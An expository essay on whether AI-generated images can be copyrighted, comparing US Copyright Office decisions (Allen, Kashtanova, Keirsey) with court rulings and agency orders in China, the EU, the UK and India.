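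Discussions of "control" tend to conflate two objections. In a proposal Friedmann describes, the legal scholar Shyamkrishna Balganesh would ask separately whether a claimant had too little control over the creative process and whether the claim is out of proportion to the contribution. Even if Allen did control something, his claim is vulnerable on proportion because it covers the whole picture. He could avoid that objection by claiming only the features he could trace to particular instructions, though he would have to reveal the instructions.

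Whether control is a question of fact or law affects how closely Martinez will check the agency's work. The meaning of "author" is a question of law. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes without deferring to an agency's reading, so Martinez has to decide what the word means independently. How Midjourney responds to prompts is a question of fact, and he should accept the agency's findings if substantial evidence supports them.

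The parties disagree about how the judge should review the remaining question, whether Allen had enough control. The agency's lawyers call it the application of a settled standard to the facts, which would entitle the agency to deference. Allen wants the judge to look at both the facts and the law "with a fresh set of eyes". He seems right that the judge should decide afresh how much control the law requires, since the answer would apply to every user of every system. The agency has a stronger case for deference on how much control he had in 2022. If Martinez rules against him mainly on those facts, the decision will offer little guidance about people who use other systems or keep better records.

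### Systems that edit a picture on instruction

The agency limited its conclusion to current technology because the conclusion depends on how AI systems behaved in January 2025. It wrote that systems might someday follow users' prompts so closely that the machine's part becomes rote or mechanical, like the map printer's. Prompts alone could then be enough to make the user the author.

Progress could also reduce the user's control. Some systems rewrite a prompt before acting on it. ChatGPT, for example, expanded users' requests into more detailed prompts for the image generator DALL·E 3. A person who types six words into such a system may get a better picture but determine less of what it shows.

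Following prompts more accurately would not settle the matter either, because a system still has to supply whatever the prompt leaves out. An improved model would have put the agency's cat in the wooden setting that the prompt asked for, but it would still have had to supply a breed, which the prompt didn't mention.

Editing deals with this problem more directly, because the user can see what the system supplied and change it. Allen could choose only briefly, at the end of each round. According to the agency's lawyers, he could then only accept a whole image or try again. That is slightly too simple, since he could also ask Midjourney for variations on an image. Newer systems let a user keep the image and change part of it.

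Suppose someone starts with the agency's cat picture and asks for 40 changes. They might remove the human hand, turn the cat's head toward a window, lower the newspaper until it hides the pipe, and move the lamp so that its light falls on the glasses. If the system changes only what they mention, the user is now arranging the picture rather than just ordering it, and each decision stays in the picture, much as Sarony's choice of curtain did in his photograph.

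The agency has already accepted part of this reasoning. In its 2025 report, it discussed Midjourney tools that let a user mark a region of an image and regenerate only that region with a new prompt. It said that these tools, unlike prompts alone, can let a user control "the selection and placement of individual creative elements", and that it would decide case by case whether the changes were creative enough. A user who describes the region in a sentence should be treated the same as one who marks it with a cursor, provided that the system leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

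Even forty edits would not make the user the author of the whole picture. "Make it a Siamese" is an idea, and the system draws the particular Siamese. Instructions about position come closer to expression because they leave fewer ways to comply. On the agency's reasoning, the user might own the arrangement of the cat, newspaper, window and lamp, but not the fur or the folds of the robe. Anyone else could generate a Siamese reading a newspaper, as long as they didn't copy the arrangement. To prove the claim, the user would need the starting image and a record of the edits, because the finished picture doesn't show who decided where the newspaper went.

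## Selecting, arranging and editing AI material

Someone who cannot claim copyright in any single AI picture can still claim it in the way they put several together. As with the critic's list of 50 restaurants, copyright covers the combination and not the parts, so the parts can be addresses, old songs or AI outputs. The same low threshold applies to all of them. A person must have selected or arranged the parts with the slight creativity that *Feist* requires. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) relies partly on the *Urantia* case, in which copyright protected a book of supposedly celestial messages because the followers had selected and arranged them.

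### *Zarya of the Dawn*

Kris Kashtanova wrote the text of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and generated the pictures with Midjourney, then cropped them and arranged them into panels. The Copyright Office registered the 18-page book on September 15, 2022, according to Cooley's *US Copyright Office Grants Limited Registration for AI-Generated Graphic Novel* (2023).

A month later the agency told Kashtanova that it was starting to cancel the registration. The two sides disagreed about whether Kashtanova had disclosed the use of AI. Morrison Foerster's *Copyright Office Denies Claim to Copyright in Generative AI Images* notes that Kashtanova, when announcing the registration on Instagram, said they had been "open" with the agency. The agency held that the application had not excluded the AI material.

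In February 2023 the agency replaced the certificate with a narrower one that covers Kashtanova's text and their selection and arrangement of the text and pictures, but not the pictures themselves. Kashtanova had described a process of trial and error with "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts". The agency answered that Midjourney's users have too little control over its images to be the "master mind" behind them, and later made the same objection to Allen's picture.

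Kashtanova had also retouched some of the pictures. *Zarya of the Dawn Expands Copyright Standards for AI-Generated Art* reports that the U.S. Copyright Office found changes such as shading and age lines insufficient. The Office has since described its decision less strictly, saying that edits to individual images "could provide human authorship" and that the new certificate would not exclude them. So small touch-ups may fail, but the decision does not rule out protection for larger ones.

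### What may a rival take from a 20-page comic?

Suppose a writer publishes a 20-page comic with five pictures on each page. She wrote all the words, generated about 1,000 pictures and chose 100 of them, but did not retouch any. If the agency is right that prompts did not make her the author of the pictures, her rights look roughly like this:

| What a rival does | Likely result | Why |
|---|---|---|
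| Reprints the whole comic | Infringes | The words and the layout are hers |
| Keeps her words and generates new pictures | Infringes | Her text has ordinary copyright |
| Prints the 100 pictures in her order with new dialogue | Probably infringes | Her selection and arrangement are intact |
| Uses ten of the pictures in a different story | Probably allowed | Little of her selection is left |
| Prints one picture on a T-shirt | Allowed | No person determined its expression |

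The layout of a book like this has what lawyers call thin protection, but the words have the same copyright as the words in any other comic. She loses little if readers come for the story, but if they mainly want posters of the heroine, anyone can sell them. She could improve her position by repainting the heroine's face in some panels, since a T-shirt seller would then have to leave out the face she painted.

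### *A Single Piece of American Cheese*

Kent Keirsey showed that the parts a person selects and arranges can also belong to a single picture. Keirsey runs Invoke, which sells AI image software, and Invoke (2025) says it made *A Single Piece of American Cheese* to test how far copyright would go. An AI model generated the whole picture, which shows a stained-glass face with a third eye on the forehead and flowing golden hair.

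Keirsey started with an image made from a prompt and then used *inpainting* to regenerate it region by region, as Midjourney's editing tools also allow. For each region, the system offered several versions and he picked one. He made roughly 35 such edits, according to PetaPixel's *This is the First-Ever AI Image to Be Granted Copyright Protection* (2025).

The agency refused to register the picture in August 2024. Keirsey then sent more evidence, including a time-lapse video of the picture being made, according to Lamansky's *AI Generated Art*. The agency registered the picture on January 30, 2025. Invoke had claimed only the selection, coordination and arrangement of the inpainted parts, and the agency accepted that these contained enough human authorship. The registration does not cover the individual parts.

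The copyright lawyer Patry (2025), in *Cheese and AI*, points out that the edits took about ten minutes and that the picture looks much the same afterwards. Effort doesn't count towards copyright, so Allen cannot complain that he got none for his 114 hours of prompting. But the ten minutes of edits show how little arranging can be enough for protection.

One objection is that inpainting is also prompting. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI generated image received copyright registration based on selection coordination and arrangement* (2025), a post on an AI copyright blog, calls the distinction artificial. Under its approach, the only question would be whether someone made a minimally creative selection or arrangement "through whatever means". That seems right as a statement of the rule. If a user could fix the positions of ten objects with one long prompt, it would be odd to treat that user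 worse than someone who placed the objects one at a time.

The objection does not save Allen's claim, because choosing a single finished picture does not create a combination of elements. Keirsey chose where to make each change and which version to keep, and his picture combines the results of many such choices.

In *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works*, Ladhani (2026) instead thinks the picture qualified because Keirsey altered it manually, and that he would probably have failed if he had just told the system to make the changes. That does not fit Invoke's account very well, because the system generated the content of every inpainted area. Keirsey only decided where the new pieces went and which ones stayed.

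There must also be enough pieces. Wyczik (2025), in *Originality in the Age of AI*, compares an inpainted picture to a collage of unprotected elements and expects that joining only two would usually not be enough. Nobody has said what number between two and 35 is enough.

The registration gives the finished picture strong protection. Anyone who copies the picture copies the whole arrangement, so it helps them little that the individual pieces are not copyrighted. But on the agency's reasoning, the image Keirsey started from has no copyright at all. Patry published the two versions side by side, and anyone satisfied with the earlier one can apparently use it.

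### Drawings and text that survive in the output

A person can also put their own work into an AI system and claim copyright in the parts of it that remain visible in the output. Kashtanova did this with *Rose Enigma*. They drew a masklike face with roses by hand, then gave the drawing to the image generator Stable Diffusion and prompted it for a photorealistic "young cyborg woman" with flowers coming out of her head.

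The output kept the outline of the mask, the position of the nose, mouth and cheekbones, the arrangement of the stems and rosebuds, and the shape and placement of four leaves. Kashtanova claimed those features and disclaimed the rest, including the realistic three-dimensional rendering, the lighting and the shadows. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the work in March 2023 with a note limiting the claim to human drawing that is "clearly perceptible" in the result and separable from the AI material. The prompt added almost nothing to the claim because, as Wyczik remarks, it may have suggested that the flowers were roses but did not specify that they be red.

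Ankit Sahni failed with a similar method. He gave an app called RAGHAV one of his own photographs and Vincent van Gogh's *The Starry Night* as a model for the style. The agency refused to register the resulting picture, *Suryast*, and its review board upheld the refusal in December 2023. According to Ladhani, the app had changed the photograph so much that nobody could separate Sahni's contribution from the app's, and the app had placed many of the elements. Sahni presumably still has copyright in the photograph itself.

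The two cases differ in degree. The more a system changes someone's drawing or photograph, the less of the output that person can claim, even if they wanted exactly that change. This is slightly strange, but it follows from the control test, because the copyright covers only what the person made.

The same reasoning applies to text. If an author writes a story in the first person and has an AI system convert it to the third, most of the author's sentences should remain, with only the pronouns and verb forms changed, and the author can claim them. If the system rewrites every sentence from a plot summary, much less of the author's expression remains.

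Drawing or painting on an output afterward is more straightforward because the new marks come directly from a person, though they still have to be creative enough. Removing a speck of dust would not qualify, while painting a new figure into the foreground almost certainly would. A larger human work can also include AI material without losing its copyright. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's earlier post, *Copyright Office Report on Authorship & AI* (2025), quotes the Copyright Office's example of a film with AI special effects, where copyright covers the film but not the effects alone.

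### How many works the agency has registered

In January 2025 the agency said it had registered "hundreds" of works that incorporate AI material. The number had passed 6,000 by April 21, 2026, according to Schliep (2026), in *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works*. Three weeks later the head of the agency told a Senate subcommittee that the number was more than 7,000 (Perlmutter (2026), in *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter*).

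Applicants disclaimed the AI material in these 7,000 registrations, so the total does not mean that the agency has accepted 7,000 AI pictures. At about half a million applications a year, the registrations are also less than half a percent of applications in the roughly three years since the guidance came out. Either few applicants use much AI or many do not mention it, and the figures can't show which.

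### The disclaimer

Applicants need to disclaim AI material only if a work contains more than a trivial amount of it. The same rule applies to an old recording sampled in a new song or a novel adapted into a film. As early as 1909, applicants were asked on their application forms to identify the new matter in their version of a work.

The agency says the requirement "is not burdensome" and does not ask for a list of tools or how much of the work each one produced. For the 20-page comic, "text and arrangement by the author, artwork generated by AI" would probably be enough.

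Chauvet and Mottahed (2025), in *When Registering Works Incorporating AI-Generated Material, It Pays to Be Truthful*, warn that the Copyright Office may cancel a registration if the applicant doesn't disclose AI-generated material, and that the duty to disclose extends to works registered before the Office issued its guidance. Courts can also invalidate a registration. In *Oliver v. Meow Wolf* (2023), a federal court in New Mexico did so because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude material that someone else had created.

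AI users formally face the same rule as everyone else, but it is often harder for them to follow. A publisher who reissues a public-domain novel can look up which words are old. An illustrator who used AI to fill in thirty small areas over several months may not remember which ones and can't tell from the finished image.

*My Own Three Hands* (Gates, Backman and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem in a panel for lawyers. Zachary Cooper, a legal scholar and musician, imagines an artist who finds an old hard drive with 300 pictures on it and no longer knows how they made each one, so even an honest artist would have to guess. Cooper also complains that artists would keep detailed records only in order to lose rights. Dori Hanswirth, a copyright litigator, replies that the Copyright Office is concerned with generative platforms and will not ask people to track every use of ordinary software.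 This reassurance is limited, since programs such as Adobe's now include generative tools.

Cooper's complaint about records is too strong, because Keirsey's video helped get his picture registered. But the burden is uneven, since someone who registers a snapshot doesn't have to film themselves taking it.

The agency could not check most of these statements. *Cancelling Copyrights* (2026) explains that examiners check whether a work is creative and whether the application matches the submitted copy, but not whether the claims about authorship are true. The same goes for human works, so a person could register a photograph that someone else took, but the real photographer can come forward with the original. When somebody passes off an AI picture as their own drawing, there is usually no earlier picture and no other author to object.

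A defendant in a lawsuit would have a reason to look for undisclosed AI use. But according to Gili Karev, another litigator on the panel, they would have to prove that the owner used AI and failed to disclaim it, and that the copied part was AI-generated. The evidence may also be gone. Karev notes that OpenAI normally keeps deleted ChatGPT chats for only 30 days.

So the disclaimer burdens careful AI users much more than dishonest ones. *Stay Original* (Sng, 2025) would rely on originality instead, partly because automation has long been part of human creativity. It is unclear how much work this would save, because originality also requires that the expression come from the author, and someone would still have to find out which parts did. The agency plans to clarify its disclaimer practice rather than drop it, and Perlmutter told the senators to expect more guidance later in 2026.

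### Why producers may hide their use of AI

*Regulating Hidden AI Authorship* (Noti-Victor, 2025) argues that copyright law gives producers a reason to conceal AI use, because they can lose protection by admitting it. They also have a commercial reason, since people in studies that Noti-Victor cites preferred art labeled as human-made to art labeled as AI-made. When Marvel's series *Secret Invasion* came out in June 2023, its director said that AI had generated the visuals in the opening credits, and many viewers were angry.

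The copyright incentive to hide AI use probably varies a great deal. Marvel had little copyright to lose by disclosing it, since a series keeps its copyright when its credits contain AI pictures. A seller of single AI images has much more to lose, because an image without a human author may have no copyright at all. Noti-Victor's argument is about incentives and doesn't show how many producers actually hide their use of AI. The law's treatment of Allen does set an awkward example for disclosure, though. Cooper predicts that if Allen loses, nobody will ever again admit to using 650 prompts.

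Noti-Victor's main proposal within copyright law is to use *copyright misuse*, a defense that stops owners from enforcing a copyright while they are abusing it. An owner who claims a whole work as human-made, knowing that AI generated much of it, is claiming material that belongs to the public. A court that found misuse could refuse to enforce the copyright even in the parts a person created, so the owner of a half-AI comic might be unable to stop a rival from copying the words. That would make hiding AI use much riskier, but it would also be very harsh on the artist with the old hard drive, so courts would need to limit the defense to cases where owners knew they were overclaiming. A defendant would still have to prove that the owner had used AI.

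## How other countries judge AI-assisted works

The United States and China both require a human author and some creativity, but they differ over what counts as a person's contribution to an AI-generated picture. In the United States, Jason Allen entered 624 prompts into Midjourney but got no copyright in the resulting picture. In China, a man surnamed Li won a copyright case over the fourth image he generated.

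### Li's four images

The Beijing Internet Court's *Li v. Liu* (2023) was the first Chinese judgment on whether AI-generated images can have copyright, according to *Protecting AI-Generated Images as Works of Fine Art in China* (Lin, 2025). Li wanted a photographic portrait of a young woman at dusk and used the image generator Stable Diffusion with two add-on models that other people had shared online.

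Li's prompt had about 25 terms, including "film grain", "golden hour" and descriptions of the woman's skin, eyes and braids. He also entered a *negative prompt*, a list of things the system should avoid, such as cartoons, watermarks and badly drawn hands. It had more than 100 terms, many of them repeated. Li wrote the first eight and copied the rest from an online forum. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Beijing Internet Court Grants Copyright to AI-Generated Image for the First Time* (2024) says he selected "over 150 prompts", but these were terms in his lists, not rounds of prompting like Allen's.

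Li gave the court a video that reproduced the process:

1. He set the number of steps to 33, the image height to 768 and the seed to 2692150200, along with a value that controls how closely the system follows the prompt. This gave the first image.
2. He changed the weight of one add-on model to 0.75 and got a second.
3. He lowered the seed by one and got a third.
4. He added nine terms, including "cool pose" and "best quality", and got the fourth, which he published.

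A blogger named Liu used the fourth image to illustrate a poem. Li asked for an apology and 5,000 yuan. He got the apology and 500 yuan, as Sixth Tone reports.

The judges conceded that the model had "drawn" nearly all the lines and colors. They still found the picture original, because Li had designed the woman through his prompts, arranged the composition through his settings and adjusted the results to his taste. They ruled that the model couldn't be the author because Chinese law allows only people and organizations to be authors. The model's designers weren't authors either, since they had made the tool but had no part in making this picture.

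The Beijing judges also discussed the comparison between writing prompts and commissioning a painting, which the US Copyright Office uses to argue that people who write prompts are not authors. They said that a human painter has a will and adds choices of their own, whereas an AI model does not, so only Li could be the author. But his contribution could still have been too small for authorship, as a client's usually is.

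At the hearing, Li changed some terms and settings and got different pictures. The judges inferred that other users would also get different results, so the image was not merely "mechanical". Different results are weak evidence of authorship, because lowering the seed by one also changed the picture, and a seed of 2692150199 does not express Li's taste. The argument about composition is only slightly stronger. Li explained that an image's proportions affect whether it shows a face or a whole body, but the other settings have no obvious connection with the arrangement he wanted.

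An article on ciplawyer.cn (2024) criticized the court's account of the technology and suggested that Li lacked meaningful control over the output. Neither side appealed, so no higher court considered the objection. CMS's *China* notes that Li also had to label the AI technology or model he had used, on grounds of good faith and the public's right to know. American law doesn't impose this condition on copyright owners.

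### Why some Chinese users win and others lose

A court in Changshu reached a similar result in October 2024, in a case that LexBlog describes. The plaintiff, Lin, had used Midjourney to make a picture of half a heart standing in water in front of a city, its reflection completing the heart. He then edited the picture in Photoshop. Unlike Allen, he had managed to register it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (2025).

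The judges logged in to Lin's Midjourney account to see how he had revised his prompts. National Law Review's *Chinese Court Again Rules AI-Generated Images Are Eligible for Copyright Protection* (2025) reports that they found his prompts and edits reflected his own selection and arrangement, and awarded him 10,000 yuan. They also checked Midjourney's user agreement, which gives users the rights in their outputs. Such an agreement can settle whether the company or the user owns the copyright in an output, but only if the output qualifies for copyright.

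A real estate company had also built a three-dimensional half-heart based on Lin's picture, which the court allowed because Lin's copyright covered only the picture. China Daily reports that in another case, a user named Wang won 4,000 yuan because the court found that she had exercised "control and foresight" over an image while adjusting its keywords, style and lighting.

In March 2025, a court in Zhangjiagang, China, rejected Feng's 200,000 yuan copyright claim over butterfly-shaped chairs she had designed with Midjourney. Her prompt asked for a child's chair shaped like a cute pink butterfly, with jelly and glass textures and a light background. She posted three images with the prompt, hoping to interest manufacturers. After talks with her failed, the defendants used her prompt to generate similar designs, modified them and sold the chairs. An appeal court upheld the decision.

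When the judge asked Feng to repeat the process, the same words produced a completely different picture, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Prompt-Generated Images Not Protected by Copyright*. The court took this as a sign that the design did not come from her. But a photographer can't take the same picture of a breaking wave twice either. Li could reproduce his image because he had the seed and the other settings, which shows that he kept good records, not that he controlled the picture.

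A better reason for refusing Feng copyright is that she changed nothing after the first result. Technology's Legal Edge's *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (2025) argues that the Chinese courts are applying one test to different facts. People tend to win if they revise their prompts or edit the output, and to lose if they accept the first output. This explains the results fairly well, but the difference between winning and losing cases can be small. Li made only three changes after his first image, one of them to the seed.

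The Beijing Internet Court has since become stricter about evidence. A man named Zhou claimed copyright in an AI picture of a cat pendant that a former business partner had used for promotion. He had no records of how he had made the picture, so he tried to recreate it during the lawsuit. China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* explains that Zhou had used the software to describe the finished picture, and that this description did not reveal his original prompts. He lost both the case and his appeal.

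Judge Wang Yanjie said that the same burden of proof applies to AI images and traditional works. She added that using AI takes much less intellectual effort than painting, so courts need to look more closely at what the user did, and she advised creators to keep detailed records. Taking a snapshot also takes much less effort than painting, but courts rarely ask photographers for a history of their decisions. In practice, an AI user in China may have to prove more than a photographer, even though the originality test is the same.

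AI users can claim copyright more easily when they supply a substantial human work. Mondaq's *China court decision on AI copyright creation and copying* reports that a court in Guangzhou convicted two people of illegally recording and reselling more than 1,700 AI-generated short dramas. The dramas' makers had given the system their own scripts and plot outlines as well as prompts. Such scripts would also have ordinary copyright as text under the American approach.

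None of these rulings settles the question for the whole country. On September 7, 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance on AI disputes that left open whether AI output can have copyright at all (MLex, *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open*, 2026). According to Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, the court did so because people consulted during the drafting disagreed and it wanted more experience from actual cases.

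### Can the prompts themselves have copyright?

In November 2025, a court in Shanghai's Huangpu district decided a case about prompts rather than pictures. The plaintiff had written six Midjourney prompts, each asking for a plant or animal in the style of the Art Nouveau painter Alphonse Mucha. One described a turquoise butterfly on papyrus, with biological notes and mirror symmetry. Another Midjourney account used identical prompts, and the defendants posted very similar pictures.

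The plaintiff compared the prompts to a film script, which guides other people's work but has its own copyright. The defendants compared them to search terms. In the judgment, quoted in *Copyright in AI Prompts* (Sookman, 2026), the judges found that the prompts were lists of common artistic terms, with no grammar or logical order connecting them. They also found that the prompts were only ideas, because a description of "what kind of painting I want" is not yet a painting.

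The Shanghai court left open the possibility that some prompts might qualify for copyright. Its example compares a snowfall to a spring breeze that makes thousands of pear trees blossom overnight. That line comes from a Tang dynasty poem, so someone who typed it today would not be its author. Revising a prompt many times would not help it qualify if the user were only rearranging stock phrases.

The judges also worried that copyright in short lists of keywords would stop other people from using ordinary words. That danger seems real, because only so many terms are useful in a butterfly prompt. However, Sookman points out that the classic definition in English and Canadian law requires only thought expressed in print or writing. Sookman leaves open whether other countries would also require grammar or a narrative. The court didn't consider whether the six sets of prompts might together qualify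 as a compilation. Under *Feist*, a creative choice of terms could in principle be enough, though a dozen conventional terms would be unlikely to qualify.

The ruling is hard to reconcile with *Li v. Liu*. Li's prompts were also lists of stock terms, and he had copied most of them. If such a list contains only ideas, it is unclear how entering it makes someone the author of a picture's expression. The Beijing judges could answer that Li also adjusted the settings and chose the result, but then his claim to authorship would depend mostly on three adjustments. The US Copyright Office takes nearly the opposite view, since it might protect a creative prompt but not the image made from it.

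The plaintiff would have lost anyway, because nobody had proved that the defendants controlled the other Midjourney account. National Law Review's *Shanghai Huangpu District People’s Court* (2026) adds that the decision may have little value as precedent. Shanghai's higher court still highlighted it as the first Chinese ruling on the subject, according to City News Service's *Shanghai Court Issues Landmark AI Prompt Copyright Ruling*.

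### The four-step test in Europe

European law has no special rule for AI output. Hugenholtz worked on a 2020 study for the European Commission that derived a test from the EU's ordinary case law, and he and João Pedro Quintais published an updated version in 2021. An AI-assisted output qualifies for copyright if it is:

1. a production in the literary, scientific or artistic domain,
2. the product of some human intellectual effort,
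3. the result of creative choices by a person, and
4. something in which those choices are expressed.

Most AI pictures and texts easily meet the first two conditions. To find the choices that matter for the other two, the study divides the creative process into three phases. In *conception*, a person makes choices such as the subject, genre and style. In *execution*, the system produces drafts. In *redaction*, the person selects, edits, crops or color-corrects a draft. In *Painer*, the CJEU had similarly looked at choices made before, during and after taking a photograph.

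For example, the study concluded that *The Next Rembrandt* would qualify. A team produced this new portrait in Rembrandt's style with a neural network trained on his paintings. A sports report that a system wrote without significant human editing probably would not qualify.

Hugenholtz thinks the US Copyright Office overlooks how the phases feed into one another. Each draft gives the user ideas for a better prompt, so the picture gradually comes closer to what the user decides. He therefore considers both Kashtanova's comic book images and Allen's picture works of authorship. He also thinks the Beijing Internet Court seems to have applied the study's criteria.

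Hugenholtz's argument depends on a broad view of expression. He points out that copyright has always covered more than a work's surface. In a novel it also covers the storyline, and the nineteenth-century jurist Josef Kohler called such deeper structure a work's "inner form". Hugenholtz suggests that a series of prompts can create the inner form of a picture while the machine supplies the surface. This is plausible if the prompts fix where things stand and how they relate to each other, but less so if they mostly specify a style, because anyone may paint in Mucha's style.

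The law professor Mark Lemley raised another problem. Courts usually infer copying from a close resemblance, but two people may get similar pictures from similar prompts without copying. Hugenholtz replies that this will happen mainly with simple prompts, whose outputs should not be protected anyway. He guesses that the chance of similar results falls quickly towards zero as the user adds more prompts, though he admits he has not calculated it. If the user contributed only a few prompts and chose a result, he would limit protection to identical or very similar copies.

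In a test case from October 2023, a law firm claimed copyright in an image generated from a single prompt. The prompt described two parties signing a business contract in a formal setting, such as a Prague law office, with only their hands visible. Prague's Municipal Court found too little evidence of human authorship and said that the prompt was at best an idea. This was the only ruling from an EU country that Hugenholtz could cite in 2024. Hugenholtz would also refuse protection for such a simple prompt, so we can't infer much from the case about someone who keeps revising.

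A local court in Munich refused copyright in three AI-generated logos in February 2026. The judge accepted that a person could shape an output enough through prompts to qualify for copyright, but found that the prompts in this case had left the creative decisions to the AI. The time the user spent did not matter. This was a low-level court, so other German judges are free to disagree.

The CJEU's furniture judgment from December 2025 probably makes Hugenholtz's argument harder to win, because a court must find the creative choices in the object itself. A user would have to identify features of the final picture and explain how their decisions produced those features. A long history of prompting could help as evidence, but would not be enough without such features.

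Most EU countries have no copyright register, so creators there, unlike those in the US, don't have to disclose the use of AI to an agency before suing. The status of an AI picture may therefore stay uncertain until someone copies it and a court has to decide.

### Britain's rule for works without a human author

The United Kingdom has had a rule for computer-generated works since 1988. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act defines these as works with no human author. Under section 9(3), the author of computer-generated writing, drama, music or art is whoever undertakes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". Protection lasts 50 years from the end of the year in which the work was made, instead of the usual lifetime plus 70 years, and the person has no moral rights, such as the right to be named.

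Section 9(3) would seem to cover the picture Thaler tried to copyright in the United States, since he said no human had authored it. But British courts also require a work to be its author's own intellectual creation. A person who made free and creative choices is an ordinary author, so section 9(3) isn't needed. If nobody made such choices, it is hard to say whose intellectual creation the work is.

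The conflict between section 9(3) and the originality test could be resolved in two ways. A court could ask whether the output would have been original if a person had made it. This would preserve section 9(3), but the originality test would no longer assess the personal choices it is supposed to assess. Alternatively, Parliament could treat computer-generated works like sound recordings, which British law protects without requiring originality. The right would then reward whoever organized the production, and would be closer to the EU's database right than to an author's copyright.

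The wording also leaves some doubt about who made the arrangements. In *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games* (2006), a case about a video game based on pool, the judge decided that the author of the pictures shown during play was the man who had designed the game and written its program. The judge said of the player, "All he has done is to play the game," and found that he had contributed nothing artistic and had made none of the necessary arrangements.

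A company like Midjourney could cite that decision to claim its users' pictures, but its position is not very close to that of the game's designer, who had devised the appearance of everything on the screen. Midjourney's developers have no particular picture in mind. The user decides whether there will be a picture and what it will be about, so the user seems more likely to be the one who arranges its creation.

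In a consultation that began in December 2024, the British government said it would favor removing copyright protection for computer-generated works unless there was evidence of its benefits. Its March 2026 report on copyright and AI proposed removing the protection. People who use AI as a tool in making their own creative works would keep ordinary copyright.

### Thaler's picture in India

India has a rule much like section 9(3). Since 1994, its Copyright Act has treated whoever "causes the work to be created" as the author when a computer generates something. Thaler applied there in May 2022 to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, this time naming an AI system called DABUS as the author. In 2026 he went to the Delhi High Court to get a decision on the application (Delhi High Court, 2026).

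Before the Indian Copyright Office's decision, Singhal's *Can the Indian Copyright Act Accommodate Fully Autonomous AI Generated Output?* argued that the Act's main provisions assume a human author and could not easily accommodate a fully autonomous machine. In the Office's *Copyright Office Order* (2026), dated August 31, the Registrar, Unnat Pandit, largely agreed about the machine but viewed its output more favorably. He treated originality and authorship as separate questions.

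Pandit first asked whether the picture was original. India requires a minimal degree of creativity, and he found it in the picture's arrangement of forms, colors and space. Nobody had shown that DABUS had copied an earlier work, and the result was not inevitable. The picture was not unoriginal just because a statistical process had produced it.

Pandit then asked who had caused the picture to exist. Thaler had built and configured DABUS, trained it on photographs he had taken, chosen the text it learned from, written short descriptions linking words to pictures, and started the process. He had not entered a prompt or decided what the picture would look like. Pandit still concluded that Thaler was "the person who caused this particular work to be created" and could be its author.

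That result is striking because the American control test requires the author to have determined the composition, and Thaler had not. Pandit used the word "mastermind", which the US agency had used against Kashtanova, and he cited *Sarony*. But he described such terms as aids to understanding the Indian statute, not extra requirements. He thought it would be wrong to insist that the author had selected every expressive element by hand.

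However, owning or designing a system does not by itself make someone the author of everything it produces, because the person's acts must be sufficiently connected to the particular work. By that reasoning, Midjourney's developers would have a weak claim to a picture that a user requested. The user's claim looks stronger, even though the user, unlike Thaler, did not build the system or supply its training data.

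Thaler could probably have registered the picture by naming himself as author, a change the office was willing to allow at a hearing in June. He refused unless the register also recognized DABUS as the generator, arguing that a person should not get full credit for a picture he had not directly made and perhaps could not have made. Pandit rejected the application because DABUS is not a person in law and cannot own or transfer a copyright. Thyagarajan, in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author*, reports the same two-part result.

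Pandit's reasoning about originality is open to challenge. India's Supreme Court described the test in terms of skill and judgment, which sound like human qualities. Pandit measured the creativity of the output and assigned it to Thaler afterwards, so the machine could supply all the creativity the law requires. He answered that the originality test must be read together with the rule on computer-generated works, which identifies the author separately. That is a fair reading of the statute, but it comes from an agency, and he limited his findings to this application. An Indian court might require the author to have contributed more.

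### An image refined over 30 prompts

Suppose a designer wants a poster of a lighthouse in a storm. She enters a prompt into an image generator, looks at the result and rewrites the prompt, 30 times in all. She asks for the lighthouse to stand further left, a lower viewpoint and a ship turning away from the rocks. Each prompt produces a new image. She chooses the last image, does not edit it, and keeps all her prompts and drafts. A rival then prints the whole picture.

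No court in these places has decided exactly this case, so the last two columns are predictions. Those in the American row depend on courts accepting the Copyright Office's current position.

| Where | What the designer would have to show | Predicted result | What could change the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Her prompts determined enough of the picture's expression | Probably no copyright in the image | A ruling for Allen, or a system that kept the image and changed only what she asked |
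| China | Her revisions reflect her own choices and taste | Probably copyright, because she has records | A later decision by the Supreme People's Court |
| European Union | Her free and creative choices are visible in the picture | Uncertain, and narrow protection if she wins | Clear evidence that she fixed the composition, or a CJEU ruling on AI images |
| United Kingdom | She made creative choices, or she arranged for the picture's creation | Probably copyright while section 9(3) remains, for a shorter term if she relies on it | Repeal of section 9(3), or a strict reading of the originality test |
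| India | The picture is minimally creative, and she caused it to be created | Probably copyright | A court that required more control over the expression |

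## The case for one threshold

The lighthouse designer would probably do better in the United States if a single low threshold covered every work, whatever tool its maker used. Some scholars think American law already requires this. Others want a single threshold set much higher, so that many snapshots would lose their copyright too.

Both groups start from a contrast like the one in *Reconciling Copyright Originality for Photography and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Kaiser, Song and Frankel, 2025). A court found that a New Yorker had copyright in a phone picture he took of an arrest while out walking, but the Copyright Office refused to protect Kashtanova's comic book images, which took hundreds of prompts.

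### A slight spark for everyone

The law professor Lee, in *Prompting Progress*, calls the low version the "bare minimum" approach. Another law professor, Bishop (2026), in *Brief of Professor Lea Bishop as Amicus Curiae*, defended a similar view when Thaler asked the Supreme Court to hear his case, but supported neither side. Put together, their argument has five steps:

1. The Copyright Act protects original works of authorship regardless of the tool that people use to make them.
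2. A work needs only a slight creative spark from a person.
3. Many prompts supply such a spark.
4. The spark carries over into the picture.
5. So a person who writes such a prompt is the author of the picture.

The Copyright Office can accept the first two steps and much of the third. It mainly disputes the fourth, which Lee defends and Bishop largely assumes.

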